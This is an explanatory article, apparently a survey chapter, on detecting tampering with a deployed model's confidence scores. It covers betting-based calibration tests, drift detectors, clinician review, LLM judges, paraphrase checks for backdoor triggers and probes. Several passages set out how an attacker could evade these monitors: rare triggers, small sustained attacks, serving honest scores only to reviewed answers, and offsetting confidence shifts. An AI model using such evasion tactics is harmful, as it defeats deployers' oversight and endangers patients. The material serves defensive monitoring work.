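Suppose the medical service tests its model's calibration every day with a false alarm rate of 5%, and nothing is wrong with the model. The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after a month and 99% after three months. Over a year, the service should expect about 18 false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap for anyone who monitors a deployed model.

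The deployer could divide the 5% by 365 and test each day at that stricter threshold. It would then need about three times as many labels a day to notice the same shift, and the protection would run out after a year. Testing only once, at the end of the year, is no better. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she looks after six months and finds a strong bias, an ordinary test is no longer valid, because her decision to stop depended on the data. If she waits, a later bias in the opposite direction may cancel the first one, so that the year as a whole looks fine.

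### A running bet on each labelled answer

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. It can be thought of as the result of a bet. The deployer starts with 1 unit of play money and stakes it on each new labelled answer, betting that the model's confidence is wrong.

Suppose the model gives answers at 90% confidence and the deployer suspects that only 60% of them are right. Valentin gives a standard formula for betting against the stated confidence. Each right answer multiplies the capital by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The bet is fair if the 90% is correct, because the average multiplier is then 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. The table shows the capital over eight answers.

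| Answer | Outcome | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | wrong | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | right | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 4 | wrong | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | right | 0.67 | 4.74 |
| 6 | wrong | 4 | 18.96 |
| 7 | right | 0.67 | 12.64 |
| 8 | wrong | 4 | 50.57 |

The deployer raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20, which the capital reaches at the eighth answer. The deployer can check the capital after every answer, for as long as the service runs, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%, because a fair game can't make money on average. If more than one run in 20 reached a capital of 20 and stopped there, the average capital would exceed the starting capital of 1.

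A bet on overconfidence can't detect lowered confidence, because extra right answers make it lose capital. Valentin recommends such one-sided tests for safety-critical systems, reasoning that a cautious model does no harm. Lowered confidence does cause harm in the medical service, so the deployer has to bet in both directions and average the results, which still gives a valid e-value. If the model reports 50% confidence on answers that are right 90% of the time, a bet on that accuracy multiplies the capital by 1.8 for each right answer. The capital from this bet alone would pass 20 after six right answers in a row, and the average with the opposite bet would pass 20 after seven.

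The capital also shrinks while the model is working normally. After 50 ordinary answers, the capital from the bet in the table would typically be down to about 0.00001. If tampering began then, the deployer would need about 36 more answers to get back to 1. A deployer who wants to monitor a model for years therefore has to keep placing new bets.

### PITMonitor and its rivals

Farran's tool, PITMonitor, does this, and it bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed instead of against perfect calibration. It works on forecasts of numbers, and for each one it records the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome (the probability integral transform, or PIT). If a forecast of 15 degrees has a standard deviation of 2 and the temperature turns out to be 19, the PIT is about 0.98. PITMonitor then ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed,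 every rank is equally likely, however badly calibrated the model is. After a change, the ranks bunch together, for example at both ends if the forecasts have become too narrow. PITMonitor sorts the ranks into 100 bins and bets most on the bins where earlier ranks have fallen most often.

Nobody knows when a change will come, so PITMonitor divides its starting capital among bets, one starting at each sample. Half goes on the bet that starts at the first sample, a sixth on the one that starts at the second, a twelfth on the third, and so on. Late bets get so little that one starting at the 2,500th sample would have to grow about 125-million-fold to raise the alarm by itself.

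Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 streams of simulated regression data, each with 2,500 samples before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was sudden and global in one scenario, global but phased in over 500 samples in another, and local but expanding in three steps in the last. The table compares PITMonitor with five of the seven existing detectors in the test. Each cell gives the share of streams in which the detector found the change and the average delay in samples.

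| Detector | False alarms before the change | Sudden, global | Gradual, global | Local, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
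| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

Every detector stopped at its first alarm, so a false alarm before the change ruled out a detection after it. PITMonitor's false alarm rate (3.8%) and detection rate (96.2%) add up to 100% because it detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. The delays cover only successful detections, which makes Page-Hinkley look almost instant even though it raised a false alarm in nearly every stream. Farran ran the existing detectors with their default settings, so some could probably do better with tuning.

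PITMonitor's long delay in the local scenario suggests it usually reacted only after the last of the three expansions. ADWIN, which compares recent data with older data over a window of varying length, beat it in every scenario, with fewer false alarms. But ADWIN's error guarantee covers only a single window, and the number of windows grows with the stream. If its false alarms continued at 0.9% per 2,500 samples, the chance of at least one would pass 5% after about 14,000 samples, or less than five months at 100 labels a day. A deployer who can tolerate an occasional false alarm may reasonably prefer ADWIN for its speed.

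The comparison also makes such detectors look better than they would against tampering. In the simulation, the world changed while the model stayed the same, so the model's errors increased. Farran notes that most existing detectors track errors, which tampering with confidence leaves unchanged. To detect tampering with ADWIN, a deployer would have to give it the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer.

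Farran hasn't tested PITMonitor on right and wrong answers either, which carry less information than numbers. Arnold and colleagues' definition does cover them, with some added randomness. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer would get a random value between 0 and 0.1, and a right answer would get one between 0.1 and 1. If the model is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also spread evenly if an attacker makes a calibrated model report its average accuracy for every answer, so this monitor would miss that attack too.

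### Tampering that never looks like a change

A monitor that only detects changes can't catch tampering that happened before monitoring began. If someone tampered with the weights before the deployer downloaded the model, PITMonitor uses the tampered confidence as its baseline and raises no alarm as long as that confidence stays the same.

The tests that Arnold and colleagues designed would respond, because they bet against calibration directly and need no baseline. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for yes-or-no events, which is the closest match to right and wrong answers. It estimates the real accuracy at each confidence level as the data come in and uses the estimate to place its bets. In simulations it detected slight miscalibration with realistic sample sizes, but it had less power than the classical test because it lets the tester stop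 at any time instead of fixing the sample size in advance.

For language models, a bet against perfect calibration would succeed almost at once, even without an attacker. In one of the earlier experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence on average but was right 82.9% of the time. A bet that its accuracy is 85% would typically reach 20 after about 11 answers. If the deployer has measured the calibration of a trusted earlier version, a bet against that measured calibration is more useful. An alarm then means that the model is worse than the trusted version, even if the difference arose before monitoring began.

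All these methods are weak against brief attacks because they need to accumulate evidence. Farran warns that PITMonitor may react late or not at all to a shift that quickly reverses. Someone who raises the model's confidence for one afternoon may affect only two or three of the answers that the deployer later labels. Rare triggers are no easier to detect, because even a perfectly chosen bet needs about as many labels as the earlier dilution formula gives.

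PITMonitor also becomes slower to detect a change after a long quiet period. It bases its bets on the whole history of ranks, so the bets adapt slowly once that history is long. It also compares each new value with all the earlier ones, which gradually come to include tampered values, so the signal fades if the monitor doesn't detect the change within a certain time. Farran suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting the bin counts that guide the bets. The bets would then adapt faster, but the monitor would still rank each new value against the whole history.

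PITMonitor can raise an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it worsens. Each alarm comes with an estimate of when the change happened. In the simulation, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 samples for the sudden global change, 6.8 for the gradual one and 1,839 for the local one. A deployer could compare a good estimate with the provider's record of updates, and a shift that matches no update would deserve a closer look.

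### Outcomes that arrive late

The calculations so far assume that someone marks each answer before the next one arrives. But the medical service may wait weeks to learn whether an answer was right, and often it will never learn.

The running bet can become invalid when outcomes arrive late. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) deals with forecasts for several periods ahead, where the forecaster issues new predictions before the outcomes of the old ones are known. Simply multiplying the results together then no longer keeps the false alarm rate at 5%. One remedy is to divide the forecasts into separate sequences and use a modified alarm rule across them. With a lag of three months, each sequence contains every third monthly forecast.

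Questions from different patients are a simpler case, because one outcome has little bearing on the next. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that when outcomes are independent, the guarantee still holds with late labels if the monitor processes them in the order they arrive and fixes its bet before each batch. The delay must also be unrelated to whether the answer was right, a condition that could easily fail in the medical service. A patient who received a wrong dose may complain the same day, while nobody writes in about a correct one. The first labels would then mostly be for wrong answers, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. The deployer can avoid this by choosing in advance which answers to check and waiting until all of them have labels.

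### When only doubtful answers get a label

The medical service gets most of its labels from clinicians, who check only answers below 80% confidence. If tampering raises an answer's confidence to 80% or more, clinicians don't check it, so the service loses most of the evidence that confidence has been inflated.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, 700 with 90% confidence and 300 with 60%. Clinicians check only the 300 and find 180 right, or 60%. Now an attacker raises the confidence of 100 of those 300 answers to 92%. Clinicians check the remaining 200 and find 120 right, again 60%. A monitor that uses their labels still shows perfect calibration, but 40 more wrong answers reach patients unchecked.

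*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as verification bias, a medical term that originally referred to studies that confirm a diagnosis only in selected patients. It also shows that the checked answers prove little about the rest. In the example, the clinicians know that 120 of 1,000 answers are right and 80 are wrong. Because the other 800 are unchecked, the model's overall accuracy could be anything from 12% to 92%.

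Lowered confidence instead sends more answers to the clinicians, whose labels provide evidence of the attack because most of those answers turn out to be right. A monitor based on these labels is therefore much better at detecting an attack that wastes clinicians' time than one that endangers patients.

For some models, reviewing low-confidence answers would yield hardly any labels, because they rarely state low confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's own device. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.471).

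### What random review costs

The remedy is to also check a random sample of the confident answers. Choi and colleagues divide a model's answers into confidence bands, draw a random sample from each band, and weight each band's results by its share of the answers. The resulting estimate of accuracy is unbiased even when the confidence is badly calibrated, because the method uses confidence only to sort the answers into bands.

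They tested the method by simulation on multiple-choice questions with known answers, of which GPT-5.5 got 80.5% right. With 200 labels, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 points when every band received the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when labels were allocated in proportion to band size. Most of the answers were in a few bands, so equal allocation put too many labels in bands that had little effect on the estimate.

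The table shows roughly how much labeling it would take to catch the attack on the medical service. This assumes a clinician needs five minutes to check an answer and costs $100 an hour. The number of labels is enough to detect the gap between confidence and accuracy among the answers sent straight to patients, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

| Answers raised from 60% to 92%, per 1,000 questions | Extra wrong answers sent | Gap among sent answers | Labels needed | Clinician time | Cost |
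|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 9.6 points | 70 | 6 hours | $600 |
| 100 | 40 | 4.0 points | 380 | 32 hours | $3,200 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.9 points | 7,200 | 600 hours | $60,000 |

If the service handles 1,000 questions a day and clinicians check 40 of the sent answers, the largest attack would be detected after about two days and roughly 200 extra wrong answers. The middle one would take nine or ten days to detect and let through nearly 400. The smallest would take about six months and let through more than 1,400, so an attacker can do more total damage by choosing a smaller attack.

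Random review works much faster when the errors fall in a group that the deployer can identify. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found a group of 510 answers from a Qwen language model with an average confidence of 92%, of which only about 1% were right. If the confidence were accurate, three answers drawn at random from this group would all be wrong only about once in 1,700 tries. Finding the group took 458 labels, however. The answers averaged 1,024 tokens, which suggests that a length limit had cut most of them off, so an ordinary fault can apparently produce a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than most attackers would want.

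Nobody outside the review should be able to predict which answers the clinicians will check. A server that could recognise those answers might report unaltered confidence for them and inflated confidence for the rest. The deployer should therefore record the confidence for every answer before choosing which ones to check.

### Judges that may err

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but someone has to read an open-ended one. A second language model can act as the judge and mark every answer cheaply, though it makes mistakes of its own. If a judge accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the model's real accuracy follows from the share *q* that the judge accepts overall:

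$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For example, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones will accept 84% of a model's answers if 80% are right. To make this correction, the deployer has to know *s* and *f*, which requires human labels.

Choi and colleagues calculated whether this saves labels compared with checking a random sample by hand. They had eight models judge each other's answers to text questions, which made 56 pairs. The judge saved human labels in only six. On questions with images, no pair saved any labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to text questions correctly 84% of the time, but using it would take four times as many human labels as checking at random. Most of GPT-5.5's answers are right, so a judge that accepted all of them would be right about 80% of the time. Saving labels depends on how well the judge tells wrong answers from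 right ones. These figures leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure *f*, so they overstate how useful the judges are.

A judge that tends to accept the model's own mistakes is especially poor at catching inflated confidence. If the judge and the model come from the same provider, the same person might also have tampered with both.

It is safer to have the judge mark every item and have people check a random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with human audits of 5%, 10% and 15% of the items (500 to 1,500 labels). The method kept its error guarantee when the judges were all biased in the same direction, and when the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82. The guarantee comes from the random audits, and a better judge only reduces the number of human labels needed.

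The judge can also help choose which answers people check, but it is risky to check only rarely the answers it is sure about. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain this risk in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, for a running bet on whether an update has changed a model's accuracy. Labels that were less likely to be selected have to count for more to keep the estimate unbiased. If people check a type of answer a hundredth as often as under uniform sampling, each label of that type counts 100 times as much. One surprising label could then wipe out the capital, so every bet has to stay small and the evidence grows slowly, even if no such label ever appears.

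A common rule, Neyman allocation, rarely checks the answers that the judge is sure about. It needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead set a minimum amount of checking for each question, in proportion to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. They studied accuracy, not calibration, but the lesson also applies to the medical service, where the confident answers can go most badly wrong.

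### Checks that need no labels

A deployer can also monitor the confidence scores, which take no extra work to collect. If the medical service normally holds 30% of its answers for a clinician and one day holds 40% of 1,000 answers, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. In the attack that raised the confidence scores of 100 answers in every 1,000, the held share fell from 30% to 20%. That drop would also have been obvious within a day, although the attack couldn't be seen in the clinicians' labels.

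Even a rare trigger may show up this way if it flattens confidence. Suppose that one in every 10,000 answers normally falls below 20% confidence, and a trigger pushes ten more that low. The deployer would easily notice eleven such answers where they expected one, and could have a person check those eleven.

But harder questions can have the same effect. If average confidence falls from 85% to 75%, the model may rightly be less sure because the questions have become harder, or someone may have lowered its confidence on the same kind of questions. The confidence scores look identical in both cases. Accuracy is 75% in the first case and 85% in the second, and labels for about 100 randomly chosen questions are enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a rise in confidence can mean that the questions have become easier. Label-free checks are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect labels.

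Estimates of performance from unlabelled data can't replace labels, because they all depend on assumptions. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several of these assumptions, including one existing method's assumption that the model is calibrated on the new data. An attacker who tampers with the model's uncertainty breaks that assumption. The same problem affects *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), which used a model's confidence to detect when its performance fell on medical images. Confidence followed performance more directly than changes in the images did, since those changes didn't always make the model worse. But it would mislead a deployer if the model's confidence had been tampered with.

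An attacker who knows about these checks can also keep the overall distribution of confidence the same by lowering confidence in one right answer each time they raise it in a wrong one. Asking the service the same questions at regular intervals rules out a change in question difficulty, and researchers have tracked token probabilities on live services this way. However, fixed questions are unlikely to contain a trigger.

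With labels, a deployer can partly separate a change in difficulty from a change in what the scores mean. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, did this for models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance and repay early, but the model may still rank them correctly. Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether the loans repaid early are the ones with high scores. The medical service could similarly take the number of wrong answers as given and test whether they are still mostly the low-confidence ones.

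This would catch a server that halves the log-odds of every score, which turns 90% into 75% but leaves 50% unchanged, so the scores move closer together. It would miss a server that divides the odds by three, which also turns 90% into 75% but shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Catching that requires a monitor of the overall level. On real mortgage data, with 20,000 loans scored each month, a level monitor that Xu started in January 2016 first crossed its threshold in January 2018. The shift may have begun after January 2016, so the delay in detecting it may have been shorter than two years.

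### Official guidance, and what deployers do

Deployers have little official guidance on choosing among these methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), catalogues open problems but doesn't set out a method. Participants said that monitoring lacked trusted standards, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they had no settled way to establish a baseline or decide how large a deviation should trigger a review.

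Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth as a barrier and cite research that found correct answers were often late, costly or unavailable. Some of their participants asked how human review should work alongside model judges as services grow. One participant called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated". Another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

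The report sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks that a system still works as intended, while security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attacks and misuse. Tampered uncertainty belongs in both. If an organisation assigns these categories to separate teams, one team could easily dismiss a shift in confidence as ordinary drift before the other hears of it.

Monitoring is especially important in health care, but a review of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 9% included a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which cites the review, adds that existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and tends to begin only after something has gone wrong.

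## Comparing a model's confidence across prompts, samples and signals

Most of the checks so far need people to mark answers right or wrong. A deployer can avoid that by comparing different measurements of the model's confidence. If two patients ask the same question in different words, the right answer is the same, so the model's confidence should be about the same. Token probabilities, stated confidence and sampling agreement should also roughly match, since deployers use all three to judge how likely an answer is to be right. A large mismatch can be a sign of tampering even on a single question, whereas a calibration check has to average over many answers.

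But mismatches are also common in models that nobody has tampered with. Nearly all the published evidence comes from such models, because researchers developed these comparisons to improve calibration or to find wrong answers. Obadinma and Zhu did study attacks, measuring how far they moved stated confidence, but did not build a detector from the comparisons. The published figures therefore give some idea of how often these comparisons would raise false alarms, but very little idea of how often they would detect tampering.

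### Asking the question in different words

For this test, a program rewords each question several times, and the deployer gives the model each version in a separate conversation. Suppose a patient's question contains the phrase that triggers a backdoor, and the four rewordings omit it. The medical service raises an alarm if the model's confidence for the patient's wording is more than 30 points from its median confidence for the rewordings. The service chose that limit because only 1% of ordinary questions exceed it. The table shows invented figures for four kinds of tampering.

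| | Phrase lowers confidence a lot | Phrase lowers confidence a little | Phrase raises confidence | Drug's name lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's wording | 18% | 72% | 92% | 18% |
| Rewording 1 | 88% | 88% | 57% | 19% |
| Rewording 2 | 91% | 91% | 52% | 17% |
| Rewording 3 | 86% | 86% | 60% | 18% |
| Rewording 4 | 90% | 90% | 54% | 20% |
| Gap from the median | −71 points | −17 points | +36.5 points | −0.5 points |
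| Alarm | yes | no | yes | no |

The test catches large shifts in both directions. It misses the drop to 72%, although that drop is enough to hold the answer for a clinician to review. It also misses the last case, because all the rewordings still name the drug and so contain the trigger. The deployer could ask about a different drug, but an untampered model might rightly be more or less sure of that answer.

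Rewording a prompt removes a trigger that depends on exact words or syntax if the new version drops them, and a trigger that depends on style, such as Shakespearean English, if the new version is in plain modern English. A trigger tied to the subject or meaning survives. The deployer has to reword the question itself, because the backdoors that Zeng and colleagues built mostly kept working when only the surrounding instructions changed.

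Tampering that affects every question passes the test, since the model's confidence shifts together on all five versions. If the cause is an altered standing instruction, the deployer can expose it by asking the same question with a trusted copy of the instructions. That check won't reveal altered weights or a server that rescales every score.

The model under test should not reword the questions, because an attacker could train a tampered model to keep the trigger whenever it rewords one. Biéchy and colleagues had the model do its own rewording in their experiments, which was reasonable because they were studying untampered models.

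The test can save a lot of human work when triggers are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 questions contain the trigger, and it moves confidence by more than 30 points. The alarm flags those ten and about 100 ordinary questions. One person could read all 110 in a day and might notice the phrase that the ten share. A calibration check on all the traffic would need about 2.2 million labels to detect a 50-point shift this rare, according to the earlier dilution formula. However, the test requires the model to answer 50,000 prompts instead of 10,000.

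### How far wording moves an untampered model's confidence

The 1% false alarm rate in this example is invented, and a deployer would have to measure the real one. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure of the background noise. For each question, the measure takes the standard deviation of the confidence scores across prompts that mean the same and produce equivalent answers, then averages this over all questions. This average would make a poor alarm. The five scores in the table's first column have a standard deviation of 28 points, but if only one question in 1,000 contains the trigger, that question adds less than 0.03 points to the average. The deployer needs to know how large the gaps usually are on individual questions.

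In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tried a version that needs only one extra answer per question. They put about 2,000 factual questions to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, then asked again and made the new answer begin with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Right answers stayed the same 83% to 90% of the time and wrong answers 33% to 48%, depending on the phrase and the question set.

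A deployer who treated every changed answer as a sign of tampering would therefore have flagged 10% to 17% of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones. Over 10,000 questions, that would mean at least 1,000 false alarms, and ten real cases of tampering would be hard to find among them. Flagging the wrong answers still has some value, since a clinician ought to see them anyway. The added phrases also lowered the model's confidence when it was right, typically reducing the average token probability by 11% to 18% of its original value.

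Newer models vary widely. Biéchy and colleagues asked four reasoning models graduate-level questions from many subjects, repeating each question ten times in the same wording and ten times in different wordings. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer and the entropy of the ten answers, which is zero when all ten agree.

| Model | Accuracy, same wording | Accuracy, reworded | Entropy, same wording | Entropy, reworded |
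|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47% | 44% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 50% | 29% | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 68% | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Rewording barely affected GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model of the four, so a shift caused by a trigger could be easy to detect in it. However, these are averages and may hide larger changes on single questions. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by 21 points, and Biéchy and colleagues suspect that the rewording altered or weakened the meaning of the questions. If so, lower confidence is appropriate, but it would still count as a mismatch in the test. The deployer should therefore check that the reworded questions have kept their meaning before acting on an alarm.

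The earlier finding that rewording and stated confidence add little to repetition comes from 36 comparisons across four models, three question sets and three measures of calibration. Rewording was significantly better than repetition in three comparisons and significantly worse in three, while stated confidence was not significantly better in any. This partly helps with detecting tampering, because rewording adds little to calibration when a model's answers hardly depend on the wording, and the test should raise few false alarms in such a model. Rewording used 63% more tokens than repetition because the model had to write the new version. Stated confidence, which a separate instance of the model supplied for each answer, used 135% more.

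Researchers can test many more versions of a prompt than a deployer can. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used 30 rewordings of each question and four versions of the instructions, or up to 120 prompts per question before any repeated sampling. A deployer could run a test of that size on a fixed set of questions after each update, but it would take too much computation to run on live traffic, where the triggers are.

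Combining instability and doubt into a single score can hide lowered confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure how much a model's probabilities change under rewording and subtract a multiple of their entropy. A high score means that the answer is unstable but the model expresses little doubt. Suppose a trigger turns 90% confidence in one option and 2% in each of five others into an even split. The change is 1.49 by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but the entropy of the even split is 1.79. With equal weights the score is −0.30, so the tampered model would appear suitably cautious.

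### Adding misleading text

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, add text to the prompt instead of rewording it. Their method applies to questions with a fixed list of possible answers. After the model has answered, the method asks again with a sentence that points to an answer the model did not choose, for example by claiming that an encyclopedia gives it. It then calculates two kinds of instability from the *k* new replies:

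$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\,\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\Bigr|$$

Here *ŷ* and *p* are the original answer and its confidence, and *ỹ_j* and *p_j* are the answer and confidence from the *j*th new prompt. Suppose the model first answers A with 90% confidence. On two new prompts containing misleading text, it answers A with 70% confidence and B with 60%. Then *μ* = 0.60/2 = 0.30, which reflects the changed answer, and *δ* = |0.90 − 0.65| = 0.25, which reflects the change in confidence.

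Jawad and Caragea tested six language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on seven sets of questions. In the four models they plotted, accuracy often exceeded 80% or 90% when *μ* was at most 0.2, and fell sharply as *μ* rose. Using both measures to scale down confidence in unstable answers cut the ECE from 23% to 7% on average. The method needs three runs for a question with three possible answers, while they used 15 runs to measure sampling agreement. They also needed 200 labelled questions per task to tune the correction.

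The method is poorly suited to detecting tampering. Adding a misleading sentence can greatly change an untampered model's confidence, especially if its answer is wrong, so an alarm based on these changes would mostly flag ordinary mistakes. The added text also leaves any trigger in place, so a model whose confidence a trigger has lowered to 17% would report about 17% before and after the addition.

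Confidence that never changed would be more suspicious. If an attacker makes the model report 80% for everything, *δ* is zero on every question. CaliDist divides 1 − *μ* by *δ* plus a tiny constant, so the model gets an enormous reliability score even if misleading text changes its answer half the time. Unchanging confidence also isn't strong evidence of tampering, because the untampered models that Dai and Wang tested gave one of their three most common confidence figures in at least 78% of their answers. The correction can't repair lowered confidence, because it multiplies the original figure by a factor between 0 and 1.

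### Asking the same question repeatedly

Repeated sampling uses the same prompt every time, so it can't compare the model's answers with and without a trigger. It does provide another measure of confidence, which is how often the sampled answers agree. If a backdoor makes six options about equally likely and the service samples at random, the most common answer in ten samples will get about 34% of the votes on average. The deployer would see that the answers disagree, but an untampered model's answers also disagree when it doesn't know the answer.

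Agreement between samples on a single question is also a noisy measurement. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard error of 14 points, and reducing the error to 5 points takes 84 samples. Biéchy and colleagues found that calibration improved little after about five samples, but they averaged over many questions. A deployer needs far more samples to tell whether confidence has shifted on one question.

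Sampling is even less useful for detecting raised confidence, because models often repeat their mistakes. In one task used by Biéchy and colleagues, models guessed a writer's gender from a short text and were right only about 60% of the time. Roughly 60% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 65% of GPT-5.6 Luna's had a sampling agreement above 90%. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that in some question sets almost half the answers were wrong even when all the samples agreed. An attacker therefore has little to gain by raising agreement further, and a deployer can't treat full agreement as proof that high readings from other confidence signals are sound.

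When all samples agreed on an answer, Ma and colleagues could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones using the raw scores that a model calculates before converting them to probabilities. The scores gave an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.50 for agreement alone. Services that return only text or probabilities don't reveal these scores.

Averaging over samples did not protect stated confidence in the attacks by Obadinma and Zhu. When they swapped, replaced and removed words in the questions, the confidence that Llama-3-8B stated after step-by-step reasoning fell by about 6 points in single answers and about 12 points when averaged over several sampled answers. For GPT-3.5, it fell by about 2.5 and 3.7 points. Some of the extra drop with averaging may be due to chance, since random sampling produces some low scores and the attacker's search keeps the edits that produced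 them.

Damaged text can also look like an attack. Biéchy and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words in easy mathematics questions with random ones. The models still answered 93% to 95% of the questions correctly, but the ECE rose from about 0.04 to between 0.17 and 0.25. A model that is right 95% of the time can hardly be overconfident by that much, so most of the calibration error must come from sampling agreement that was too low. A bad scan or a poor speech transcript might have the same effect in the medical service.

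### Comparing token probabilities, stated confidence and sampling agreement

If a model answers with a single letter, does not reason first and samples at temperature 1, token probabilities and sampling agreement should match almost exactly, because the probability of the letter A is how often the model will output A. Suppose the server reports 92% for A, but A comes up in only 55 of 100 samples. Chance would typically move that count by about 3, so it cannot explain a difference of 37. If the server reports 90% when the real figure is 80%, about 70 samples are enough to detect the difference with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. One-letter answers take little compute, and the check doesn't require knowing which letter is correct.

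This comparison can expose a server that rescales its reported probabilities or secretly changes the temperature. It works even if the server does this only for one subject or after a trigger, as long as the deployer tests some of the affected questions. It can't expose altered weights, because they change the probabilities and the samples together. The deployer also has to know the sampling settings, since some of them stop the model from choosing unlikely tokens. The comparison is impossible on services that return no token probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

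No such rule connects token probabilities with stated confidence. On one set of questions about pairs of scientific sentences, Jawad and Caragea measured an ECE of 0.35 for GPT-4o mini's token probabilities and 0.13 for its stated confidence. If its answers were about equally accurate in both measurements, the token probabilities must have been at least 20 percentage points higher on average. An alarm set to go off when the two signals differ by 20 points would have constantly flagged this model, even though no attacker was involved.

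A deployer can instead record the usual gap between its own model's token probabilities and stated confidence, and look for changes. Suppose token probabilities in the medical service normally average 95% and stated confidence averages 75%. If token probabilities fall to 60% and stated confidence stays at 75%, someone may have changed the server's reported scores. If stated confidence falls to 50% and token probabilities stay at 95%, a change to the standing instructions is a more likely cause. As with PITMonitor, this check would miss tampering that began before the records did.

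Obadinma and Zhu found that stated confidence matched token probabilities less closely after their attacks. This is the only direct evidence that comparing the two responds to deliberate tampering. They did not set an alarm threshold, so nobody knows how many ordinary prompts would cause an equally large mismatch. The comparison is even weaker in reasoning models, where the probability of the final letter carries little information.

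An attacker who changes only one signal therefore creates a mismatch with the others, but one who can retrain the weights may be able to change all of them together. Flattening the option probabilities also makes the sampled answers vary more, so those two signals still agree. Stated confidence would have to be trained separately. None of these experiments was designed to produce a model that passes such checks, so it is unclear how hard that would be, or whether the model's answers would stay the same.

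### Reading confidence from inside the model

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can also examine its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. If the probe gives an answer a 90% chance of being right and the model reports 17% confidence, the deployer has reason to investigate. This comparison could reveal tampering that changes the reported confidence but leaves traces of the model's real uncertainty in the activations.

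*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more elaborate probe called CCPS. It makes small changes to the model's final activations, records how the model responds and passes the results to a small classifier. The researchers tested it on four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Its ECE was about 55% lower than the best earlier method's, and its Brier score was 21% lower. The classifier requires labelled answers only during training.

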